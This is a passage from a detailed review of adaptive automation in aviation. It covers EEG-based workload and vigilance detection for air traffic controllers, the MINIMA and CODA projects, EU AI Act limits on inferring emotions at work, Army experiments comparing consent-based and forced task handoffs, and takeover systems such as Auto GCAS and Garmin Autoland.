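To calibrate the system, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A classifier learned which changes in theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back separated the two. The software then set a personal threshold that balanced catching hard traffic against false alarms. During the experiment it averaged the estimate over 30 seconds and switched on four aids whenever the average exceeded the threshold:

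- The display showed only critical alerts.
- A blue background marked the aircraft whose pilot was calling on the radio.
- A shrinking box drew attention to collision warnings.
- Aircraft that would not cross the student's sector disappeared from the screen.

The students still gave every instruction to the pilots, so the machine took over no control tasks. But it controlled what the students saw, much as Honeywell's scheduler controlled what soldiers heard. Aricò and colleagues don't describe any way for the students to refuse the aids, or any notice of them other than the changed display.

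Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The aids came on significantly more often in the hard part. The EEG workload index rose significantly from the easy part to the hard part only in the scenario without the aids. Students also operated the interface faster with the aids, for example when passing an aircraft to the next sector. Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues describe the ratings as confirming the EEG result.

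The lower index is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier was trained to tell light traffic from heavy traffic, and one of the aids removed aircraft from the screen. The index could therefore have fallen because the screen looked more like the light-traffic sample, even if the students were thinking just as hard. The speed measure covers menus and clicks, and the researchers do not report whether the students kept aircraft apart more safely.

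As in several earlier experiments, nobody tested the same aids at other times or all the time. Aricò and colleagues worry that constant help would leave controllers with too little to do. That concern is reasonable for automation that takes over tasks, but a controller still has work to do when an aid marks the aircraft that is calling.

### Handing work back when attention drifts

The EU-funded project MINIMA considered future airports where software guides nearly all the traffic and the controller mostly watches, which can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a countermeasure with 14 professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service. The controllers supervised simulated traffic based on real flights at Munich, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute run.

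The system could switch between two levels of automation.

| | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting aircraft into the sector | Automatic | By hand |
| Predicted conflicts and schedule problems | System resolves them | System highlights them, controller acts |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at | No reminder | Highlight after 1.5 nautical miles of flight |
| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |
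| Questions about the traffic | None | On the screen |

An eye tracker supplied the information for the reminders. At 250 knots, an aircraft covers 1.5 nautical miles in about 22 seconds.

The system used EEG to determine when to change the level of automation. For calibration, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes and answered questions about it at minutes three and five. The researchers had said that the questions could come at any time, so that controllers would stay alert until the second question and then relax. The classifier treated the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. In the adaptive run, the system checked the EEG vigilance score every five minutes. It reduced the automation if vigilance had been mostly low and restored it if vigilance had been high.

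The controllers had practiced with both levels but learned the study's purpose only afterwards. Di Flumeri and colleagues do not describe any way to refuse a switch.

Automation stayed high throughout the comparison run. The table combines the published results with performance figures from the project's own report, *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018), which covers 13 controllers. A conflict means that two aircraft were less than three nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

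| | Automation always high | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 38 | 43 |
| Conflict-free time during low vigilance | 89% | 91% |
| Conflict-free time during high vigilance | 97% | 82% |

The improvements in the average score and in the time spent at low vigilance were statistically significant. The researchers had wanted workload to rise, but its small increase was not statistically significant.

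The conflict figures, by contrast, suggest that controllers kept aircraft apart better when automation stayed high than when it adapted, though the difference was on the edge of significance (p = 0.050). Berberian and colleagues urge great caution, because some controllers believed that aircraft were ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them. That is a good reason to distrust the figures, but it leaves the experiment without usable evidence that adaptation improved performance. Di Flumeri and colleagues do not mention the figures and write that measuring performance was impossible.

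### Were the controllers better informed?

Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft significantly sooner in the adaptive run. This is the best sign that they were following the traffic more closely. But at low automation the system highlighted aircraft they had not yet looked at, which would draw their eyes even if their vigilance had not changed.

Controllers also moved their gaze less often, making 4.3 fixations per second instead of 4.6. The researchers interpret this as more careful attention to each aircraft, but it could also mean that the controllers were busy with menus.

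The system used on-screen questions to keep controllers engaged. The questions could also have measured situation awareness directly, but neither account reports how well controllers answered them. The experiment therefore does not show whether controllers knew more about the traffic or would have handled an automation failure better.

The classifier behind the vigilance score was trained on labels based on elapsed time, so it may have relied partly on slow changes over the session, such as shifting electrodes. Its training data also came only from people who were watching, so when controllers started clicking and giving instructions, their EEG could have moved away from the "low vigilance" pattern simply because they were active.

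In preliminary tests with five controllers, theta power fell and frontal beta power rose over time. Both changes count as greater engagement in NASA's engagement index, but MINIMA's researchers associated them with less vigilance. Five people are too few to determine which interpretation is right, but the disagreement shows how much the meaning of an EEG score depends on the task and the labels.

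Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should also have tested switches at random times, though they expected these to help less. Without that test, we can't rule out that a simple schedule giving every controller some manual work each quarter of an hour would have done just as well.

### One shift with a peak and a lull

Suppose a controller is handling 15 aircraft at 4:00. By 5:30 only four are left, and another wave is due at 6:30.

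At four o'clock the controller needs relief from routine work and minor alerts, and the aids from Toulouse could provide some. A system like MINIMA's would also raise the level of automation, because a busy controller is alert. But if the peak arrives while automation is low, the controller has to handle the extra tasks and the larger sector at least until the next check.

The five-minute rule also reacts slowly in a lull. If attention lapses three minutes after a check, vigilance will have been high for most of the interval before the next check, so the system changes nothing until the check after that, seven minutes after the lapse began. At the experiment's traffic rate, about seven more arrivals would have appeared by then.

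During the lull, the Toulouse system would switch off its aids, but it could not return tasks to the controller because it never took any over. MINIMA's system could return tasks, which may keep a bored controller involved. But a controller who has just handled an hour of heavy traffic may be exhausted rather than bored, and tiredness can also look like low vigilance. That controller needs a break and a colleague to take over the sector, and extra tasks would make things worse.

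If controllers need up to half an hour to get a feel for the situation, like the process operators Bainbridge observed, the system should start returning aircraft to them by about six o'clock to prepare them for the next wave, whatever the EEG shows. To cover the whole shift, it would have to combine a traffic forecast with separate estimates of workload, vigilance and fatigue.

### Calm competence and inattention

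An experienced controller with four well-separated aircraft may sit back, glance at each one every half minute and know exactly where they are going. The controller's EEG could resemble that of someone whose mind is wandering. A system that confuses the two states would enlarge the sector, ask questions and return tasks to a controller who was already doing the job well.

Berberian and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, their classifier was 82% accurate at distinguishing the first five minutes of a 20-minute run from the last five. Suppose each five-minute check were 82% accurate whether the controller was attentive or not, and a controller were inattentive at two of the 12 checks in a quiet hour. On average, the system would detect 1.6 of the two lapses and wrongly flag 1.8 of the ten attentive periods, so more than half of its interventions would interrupt a controller who was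 paying attention.

Giving a vigilant controller one unnecessary task in a quiet hour does little harm. Repeated unnecessary tasks take away a chance to recover before the next traffic peak, and controllers might start clicking through menus to look busy. Classifying an inattentive controller as vigilant is more dangerous, because automation stays high and the controller's attention declines further.

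Gaze and behavior could help distinguish the two. If the controller has looked at every aircraft recently, the system could change nothing. If not, it could first highlight the neglected aircraft, and return tasks only if the controller does not respond. MINIMA's eye tracker collected the necessary data, but the system did not use gaze to choose the level of automation.

### CODA and the predicted peak

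A later project, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), tried to act before the controller's workload rose. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's research program on air traffic management, supported CODA from September 2023 to February 2026. The project cost about €2.1 million, and its partners included the international federation of controllers' associations. CODA predicts traffic and the controller's tasks, workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, then proposes tasks or flights for an AI to handle. Its sensors include an EEG headset and a device that measures skin conductance, according to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*.

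*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presents the final results. Four controllers tested the system in Madrid in March 2025, with traffic that rose steadily, fell steadily or had two sharp peaks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal to give a flight to the AI. At the higher level, the system assigned flights itself, and the controller could take them back. The interface marked the AI's flights with yellow circles, showed the controller's current and predicted mental state, and explained why the system had acted. This gave controllers much more information than they had in either of the earlier experiments.

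Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts in peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, partly because controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. CODA's notice about the same validation nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. With four participants, even the favorable results are preliminary. The project rates its work at level 2 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity, far from use in a control center.

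Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and barely changed over time. This weakness matters most during a lull, when the system should detect that attention is about to lapse.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's fullest account of its rules. The design has three modes. In the manual mode, the assistant only informs the controller. In the next, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the strongest, it starts the task by itself but gives the controller a short time to veto. The assistant may handle routine work such as changing transponder codes, but the controller always remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart, detecting conflicts and handling emergencies.

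The system rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. For each it calculates

score = weight × current rating + (1 − weight) × predicted rating

and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. If traffic is light now but a peak is coming, and both ratings count equally, the traffic score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The assistant could then offer help before the controller is overloaded. If the estimate of the controller's state is unreliable, the system cannot enter the strongest mode.

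In a lull, this rule could wrongly lead the assistant to take work away from a bored controller, because the rating of the controller's state combines workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance into a single need for support. If low vigilance raises that rating to 3, the highest score is 3 even with almost no traffic. Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that the controller's state should increase automation only when traffic or task load is also high. That condition would prevent the mistake, but the formula does not include it.

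Another European project, TADA, is building an assistant from records of controllers' past work to help them sequence arriving aircraft. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the project's final validation for after April 2026. Hamann (2026), however, concludes in *Windows into the mind* from research on pilots that obtaining reliable and valid brain measurements for adaptive systems "may not be as easy as it seems".

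### What the recordings mean for an employee

The controllers in these experiments volunteered. At work, an employer might require the headset, and a controller who refused could seem to have something to hide. European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can consent freely, because employees depend on their employers.

An EEG recorded to decide when to show a display aid may also reveal signs of epilepsy or poor sleep. Controllers must hold a medical certificate to work, so the recording could end someone's career.

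Even the processed estimates are sensitive. Veyrié and colleagues want the system to log which rating crossed which threshold, so that safety experts can examine its decisions later. After a near miss, the same log could show that the controller's state had been poor for ten minutes. Investigators would want that information, and a manager might also want it when deciding whom to discipline or promote.

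The researchers write that their rating is not a judgment of fitness for duty. But CODA also proposed an index that uses controllers' workload, stress, vigilance and fatigue to set acceptable limits for their performance. An employer could easily use such an index to rank staff. To prevent this, a control center could process the signals at the controller's desk, delete the raw recordings after each shift and agree with the union on who may see the remaining data.

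### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory recitals say that emotions include states such as happiness, anger and shame, but not "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". As an example of this exclusion, they give systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

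A system that only detects tired controllers is therefore probably outside the ban. Systems that estimate workload or vigilance probably are too, since these concern how hard people are thinking and how closely they are paying attention, although the recitals mention neither.

Stress is harder to classify because it is both a bodily and an emotional response, and it appears in neither list. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) do not allow employers to use the exception for medical and safety reasons for general monitoring of stress levels, or for systems that detect burnout or depression. This suggests that the Commission regards at least some stress detection as inferring emotion. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

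An air traffic service could argue that it measures stress only to prevent collisions. Under the guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, so this purpose would fit, but the system should also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity is hard to show, because stress was one of the two states CODA predicted least accurately, and an assistant can respond to traffic, workload and fatigue without measuring stress. Leaving stress out would avoid most of the legal uncertainty and probably reduce performance only slightly.

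The experiments raise fewer questions because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. In daily operation, a system that avoids the ban could still count as high-risk, a category that includes AI that allocates work based on a person's behavior or traits. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

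## Army pilots: forced handoffs, voluntary handoffs and explanations

CODA asked controllers to approve some transfers and explained why it had acted, but a trial with four controllers could not show whether either feature helped. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested both features with 24 pilots. The report, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025), compares handoffs that need the pilot's consent with those that don't, and displays with and without explanations of the automation.

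The researchers expected consent and explanations to lower workload, improve situation awareness and increase trust. In the laboratory's earlier review of aviation research, Vogl and colleagues had called transparency crucial and recommended that pilots always be able to override the automation. After the experiment, the researchers still recommended consent but advised the Army to leave explanations off the display during most operations. The published figures support the advice on consent much better than the advice on explanations.

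### A workload model in place of sensors

The pilots did four tasks at once, using the laboratory's version of the task battery from NASA's brain-wave experiments. They did the tracking task and the fuel task, in which pumps occasionally failed. They also pressed a matching joystick button within five seconds when one of four lights came on, and changed radio settings when they heard their call sign.

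The automation responded to simulated workload readings instead of body sensors, because the researchers considered it technically infeasible, for now, to turn noisy bodily signals into usable commands. They used Army software called IMPRINT, which estimates workload from how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other, to score all 192 possible combinations of the tasks. During a session, the controller (the software that shifted tasks) looked up the score for whatever the pilot was doing. It tracked this score over the previous 10 seconds and could project it 5 seconds ahead because the scenario file listed every coming event.

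When the workload score rose above an upper limit, the controller automated the task that would lower the score most. Suppose the limit is 30, and a radio message just after a pump failure raises the score to 34. Automating the tracking task would lower the score to 22, the radio task to 26 and the fuel task to 28, so the controller chooses tracking. When the score fell below a lower limit, the controller chose a task to give back to the pilot.

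This method lets researchers study handoffs without the errors that bodily sensors introduce. But like any workload model built in advance, it doesn't account for the condition of the actual pilot. A real aircraft also has no file listing the next five seconds' events. The experiment therefore tested how a machine should take and return tasks, not whether it can detect an overloaded pilot.

### Switches and a panel

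Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handoff and display.

With voluntary handoffs, the switch for a task turned red to suggest automating it or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the controller made the change itself, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it, or automate any other task. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) defines forced automation the same way, as a change that also locks the operator out. The comparison therefore cannot separate the harm of not asking the pilot from the harm of not letting the pilot take the task back.

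A panel on the right of the screen displayed the explanations. It showed the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a change, and it gave pilots some ability to adjust how the controller made decisions. Without the panel, pilots had only the switches.

The researchers' labels for the two displays, "transparent" and "opaque", exaggerate the difference between them. The opaque display still had a switch for each task and showed suggestions in the voluntary sessions. The transparent display showed when the controller would act, which is only part of what a pilot might want explained.

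The researchers set the automation to score about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, about as well as a novice or slightly better. Pilots therefore had good reason to keep doing some tasks themselves.

### Frozen screens and wandering eyes

The researchers tested awareness by freezing the task without warning and questioning the pilots, much as Smith and colleagues had done. Pilots had to say which lights were on (perception), which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round (comprehension), and how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating (projection). Each score ran from 0 to 1. The researchers also used a questionnaire and recorded how pilots spread their gaze and how often they looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks.

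The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and an eye tracker, which recorded how long pilots looked at a task while the machine was doing it. They assumed that pilots who trusted the automation would check it less. They also adjusted the results for each pilot's general tendency to trust automation, which the pilots had rated before the experiment.

The researchers merged about ten measures each of workload, awareness and trust into combined results. The table gives effect sizes as η² (eta squared), roughly the share of variation in a result associated with one design choice, after removing stable differences between pilots.

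| | Effect of explanations | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (.35) | Not significant (.07) |
| Situation awareness | Lower (.29) | Higher (.58) |
| Trust | Not significant (.11) | Higher (.34) |

The directions in the table are as the researchers reported them. They found that the effect of explanations on workload (.29) and awareness (.24) depended on the type of handoff. They concluded that voluntary handoffs without explanations were the best combination and forced handoffs with explanations were the worst.

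### Individual scores that contradict the summary

The averages for individual measures do not support the conclusion that explanations raised workload. The researchers had reversed the task scores so that higher values meant more workload. The table below restores the original direction, so higher task scores mean better performance.

| | Forced, no panel | Consent, no panel | Forced, with panel | Consent, with panel |
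|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the automated fuel task | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

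Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for the lights, differed significantly between the displays. Both were better with the panel, with a very large effect for multitasking efficiency (.92) and a smaller one for the lights (.46). Vogl and colleagues nevertheless write that the panel degraded both. They seem to have forgotten that they reversed the scores, although an error in the published averages could also explain the contradiction.

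The pilots rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel. Their pupils widened slightly less with the panel, but this difference was not significant.

The researchers produced the combined result with a statistical method that regroups the measures into components, and the direction of each component is arbitrary. A significant result therefore means that the panel changed the pattern of scores, but only the individual measures can show whether workload went up or down.

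The results for awareness are mixed. Comprehension was somewhat better without the panel, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.70. Projection was much better with it, at 0.63 compared with 0.29, although the researchers write in their summary that projection was better with the opaque display. They scored numerical answers by their distance from the true value, so a high projection score could conceivably mean a large error. But they also state that higher values always mean better awareness.

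The reported results for the worst combination, forced handoffs with explanations, are also inconsistent. One table lists lower workload, while the conclusion describes workload as elevated.

### What consent improved

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and the difference was large with either display. However, at least one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated, and pilots who flip a switch themselves are more likely to remember it. The higher scores may reflect better knowledge of what the machine was doing more than better knowledge of the simulated aircraft's state. That knowledge is still valuable, as Rouse had warned in earlier research that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling.

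Pilots also did much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs, averaging 69 compared with 44 for forced ones. This was the largest effect of consent on any workload measure (.65). One possible reason is that setting the radio takes several steps, and a forced handoff could interrupt a pilot halfway through. Pilots who controlled the handoffs could finish the message first.

Perception scores were significantly lower with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.64. Watching for suggestions and deciding whether to accept them may have drawn the pilots' attention away from the lights.

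The effect on trust is less certain. Only one individual trust measure remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several at once. While the fuel task was automated, pilots spent about 26% of their gaze time on it under forced handoffs and about 13% under voluntary ones. The questionnaires showed no significant difference.

Pilots may also have watched the automated fuel task for reasons other than distrust. Under forced handoffs, the controller could return the task at any moment, so pilots had good reason to keep track of the tanks. The automation was imperfect, so some checking was appropriate. The researchers write that consent improved the calibration of trust, meaning how well trust matches the system's reliability. But they kept reliability constant, so they could not test whether pilots adjusted their trust to it. The measure is also based on little data, because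 automation was in use for an average of only 6 to 15% of the time.

In a companion experiment, reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army pilots on the same task battery. The pilots' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally whether the researchers set its reliability to 70% or 90%.

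### Should explanations be off by default?

Most other experiments support the use of explanations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical work. Only two found that more transparency increased workload, and the others that reported on workload found no change or a reduction. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others no effect. Explanations helped most clearly when people had to judge the machine's proposals. People given explanations accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones.

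In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, explanations also helped people make correct decisions faster and lowered their perceived workload. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites research in which explanations made people more inclined to agree with the automation, so they used it less accurately.

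The Army experiment has the advantage of testing pilots, whereas 12 of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other people without expertise in the job. But the pilots had little chance to benefit from an explanation, because the controller followed the same workload model throughout and the researchers did not deliberately make it suggest the wrong task. The automation made mistakes in doing the tasks, but the panel showed workload and limits, which would not help a pilot notice a wrong radio frequency.

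Where explanations appear also matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, with some of this information placed next to the components. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded faster and found the work less complex. In the third, separate displays described an automatic system that ran the whole plant. Crews noticed fewer problems with these displays than without them, and their workload did not change.

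The Army's panel resembled the third arrangement because pilots had to look away from their tasks to read it. It also had settings for them to adjust. A short message beside the fuel tanks, such as "automated: high workload", might take less attention and give the pilot more information about that particular change.

The simulation was also simple, and the sessions were short. Pilots might ignore the panel once they had learned the system, or need it more when something unfamiliar happened. The researchers acknowledge the simulator's limits and plan to test in more realistic simulators and real aircraft.

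The experiment provides little support for making opaque displays the default in Army aircraft, because the combination of consent and explanations had the highest multitasking and radio scores and the lowest workload rating. A designer who followed the advice too literally might also remove information that the opaque display kept, such as the switch for each task.

### Can an overloaded pilot consent?

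Asking for consent helps pilots know who is doing what, but they have to notice the suggestion, judge it and press a switch, which is hardest when they most need relief. The laboratory's earlier review includes a system that used EEG in real flight to predict when pilots would fail to hear an alarm. A pilot too busy to hear an alarm could easily miss a switch turning red.

The companion experiment is more encouraging because pilots were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher. However, Ranes and colleagues ran five-minute trials in which a missed prompt had no serious consequences. The pilots may also have accepted suggestions because they were too busy to judge them. They used the automation similarly at 70% and 90% reliability, which suggests that they did not weigh its quality closely.

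Pilots also preferred to hand off some tasks over others. In the companion experiment, they switched on automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for the fuel task and 51 for tracking, but in only 24 or 25 for the lights or the radio. A workload model might choose to automate the radio because that frees the most capacity, even though the pilot wants to keep listening. If the system needs the pilot's consent, the pilot can correct that choice.

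The drawback of requiring consent is that relief depends on the pilot. In the main experiment, modeled workload varied five to seven times as much from pilot to pilot under voluntary handoffs as under forced ones. Some pilots evidently carried much more work than the controller would have left them. They may have been coping well, or they may have missed suggestions that would have helped. It is impossible to tell which from the published averages.

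### Veto windows and the meaning of silence

The Army's voluntary handoffs were level 5 on the ten-level scale, meaning the machine needed the pilot's approval, so a pilot who was too busy to answer kept the task. With a veto window, which is level 6, the machine would have taken over the task unless the pilot refused in time.

A pilot's failure to answer a prompt can justify a takeover because it is a sign of overload. In the earlier example, overload was rare and only 14% of alarms were correct. Suppose overloaded pilots fail to answer 60% of prompts and other pilots fail to answer 10%. Of 1,000 prompts, 140 reach overloaded pilots, who leave 84 unanswered, and 860 reach other pilots, who leave 86 unanswered. About half of the unanswered prompts come from overloaded pilots. That would justify a takeover even if takeovers did twice as much harm, in which case the threshold would be 18% and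 the alarm alone, at 14%, would not meet it.

The argument fails if pilots often ignore prompts for good reasons. A pilot lining up for landing, for example, may see the prompt and decide to deal with it later. If pilots who are coping leave half of their prompts unanswered, they account for 430 of the 514 unanswered prompts, and the probability that an unanswered prompt indicates overload falls to 16%. Designers would need to measure how often coping pilots ignore prompts before treating silence as agreement.

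They would also have to set the length of the window, because too short a window effectively forces the handoff and too long a window delays help. The Army controller predicted only five seconds ahead, so a five-second window would use up its entire forecast. A system that predicts demand several minutes ahead could leave much more time. Veyrié and colleagues held workshops with air traffic controllers on how far ahead such a system should show its plans and when transfers should happen.

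A veto window also puts the burden on pilots who are coping, because they have to interrupt their work to keep a task they were doing well. This is a minor nuisance if the machine takes over the fuel pumps and the pilot can take them back a moment later, but much more serious if the machine starts something irreversible.

### Agreeing before the flight

Pilots could also consent in advance, when they have time to think. Before a flight, a crew might allow the machine to manage fuel and radio frequencies whenever workload is high, but never to change the flight path during a landing. The Dutch warship system already let users set limits like these.

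Advance consent takes no attention during the emergency and leaves the pilot with authority over the general arrangement. But it might not help comprehension the way voluntary handoffs did in the Army experiment. If that benefit came from flipping the switch, a pilot who agreed to the rule two hours earlier would not get it. The machine would have to announce each change clearly, perhaps with a spoken phrase such as "fuel automated", and keep showing which tasks it is handling.

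The crew also cannot foresee every situation. An agreement to let the machine handle routine radio calls may be sensible until another aircraft reports an emergency on the same frequency. Pilots must therefore notice when the agreement no longer fits the situation, and they need a quick way to suspend it.

A designer could combine the two methods. The crew would agree in advance which tasks the machine may take over if they don't answer a prompt. For those tasks, the machine would announce the change and give the crew a few seconds to veto it. For all other tasks, it would wait for the crew's approval. The Army experiment tested neither method, so this combination would need its own trials, including some in which the machine proposes the wrong task.

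### Explanations on request

The researchers suggest that pilots could call up explanations when they want them. This keeps the display simple, but pilots must notice that they need information and then request it, which is the problem Rouse identified with asking for help.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two studies to test whether people use automated advice more accurately when they can choose how much explanation to see. Participants picked the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. When they had the choice, they selected the fuller explanation on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. They used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display.

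The fixed displays did not differ in accuracy either, but people decided faster with the fuller explanation. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their experiments with this task, fuller explanations improved accuracy and lowered perceived workload. Their participants only had to judge advice, while the Army pilots had four tasks to do at once, so the results may not apply in a busy cockpit. Even so, they weaken the case for hiding explanations by default.

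A system could instead show a brief reason with every change, and show the graphs and settings only when the pilot presses a button. The pilot would then learn why the fuel task had moved without having to ask, and could examine the workload estimate later.

### Force only in emergencies

Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision or a loss of control. They also want the machine to give a clear reason and let the pilot resume control quickly. Pilots in their forced sessions could not take control back this way, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm of a takeover that the pilot can reverse.

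If forced takeovers almost never happen, a pilot may not understand the first one, and may fight the controls or wait too long to resume flying. The laboratory's earlier review suggests training pilots with frequent failures and changes of control, which would make a forced takeover less surprising.

The designer must also decide when the system can safely return control quickly. A pilot who was only busy should get the aircraft back on request, but a disoriented pilot may demand it while still misjudging which way is up. Returning control immediately could then cause the crash that the takeover had prevented. An unconscious pilot can neither consent to a takeover nor veto it, so only a forced takeover or another person can save the aircraft.

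## Aircraft that take over from a pilot who cannot fly

Some aircraft already take control without the pilot's approval when the pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The systems in service act when the aircraft's instruments detect a danger, such as ground ahead or a loss of cabin pressure, or when the pilot has stopped responding. They do not try to measure the pilot's mental state.

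### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on US F-16 and F-35 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software predicts a collision from precise navigation, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It does this whether the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, because it has no information about the pilot's condition.

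Choosing when the system should take over is hard because fighter pilots often fly toward the ground on purpose, and a system that acts too early gets in their way. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes tests in which pilots dived at the ground at many angles and did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point a capable pilot would normally have pulled up.

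Earlier systems used a fixed altitude, and a simplified calculation shows why that works badly. Suppose a fighter dives at 250 meters a second with its wings level. After gravity, a 5 g pull leaves an acceleration, a, of about 39 m/s² to bend the path upward. If v is the speed, the aircraft loses this much height before it levels off:

height lost = v² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) / a

Both reaction times in the table are measured from the last moment when a pull-up would still clear flat ground, assuming that the system acts with 0.5 seconds left.

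| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height at which the system acts | Height at which a pilot would normally have pulled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 210 m | 280 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 800 m | 910 m | 1,130 m |

A fixed trigger at 910 meters would interrupt the shallow dive about 500 meters too early, and one at 280 meters would be far too late for the steep dive.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness under high g-forces and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and leveled off. The instructor watching could not tell at first whether the software had recovered the aircraft or the student had woken up in time.

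The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities, but the 98% reflects its expected capability rather than its record in service.

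### Nuisance activations and the override

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the engineers ranked avoiding unnecessary pull-ups above saving the aircraft. Pilots are in control during almost every hour they fly, so a system that kept interrupting them would spoil their missions. They would probably want to switch it off, which would leave them without its protection.

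*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists further requirements under the principle "do no harm". The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or lead to uncontrollable flight, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

A pilot quoted by the military aviation blog Fighter Sweep counted three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying by one squadron. The hypothetical overload detector in the earlier example, with about three false alarms a minute, would produce about 180,000 in that time. The pilot's count is informal, but the gap is plausible because an aircraft's path over the next few seconds is much easier to predict than its pilot's workload. Many early complaints involved strafing, in which pilots dive at a ground target and fire their guns. The same pilot said that the system does not intervene if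 the attack is flown correctly, but pulls up if the aircraft is too slow and shallow or too fast and steep.

Pilots can override the pull-up. This allows a pilot with a good reason to continue to do so, but a disoriented pilot could cancel the maneuver that would have saved them. According to the Dutch aerospace research center NLR, an early test team let pilots override the system at all times because pilots insisted on having final authority, then changed its mind after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots. The system that entered service nevertheless has an override. The override probably matters little in the cases the system was built for, since an unconscious pilot won't use it and a distracted one has less than a second to react.

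### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds, whereas Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019 for small aircraft, completes the flight. It chooses a nearby airport, avoids terrain and other obstacles, sends automated radio messages to air traffic control and lands. About 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews.

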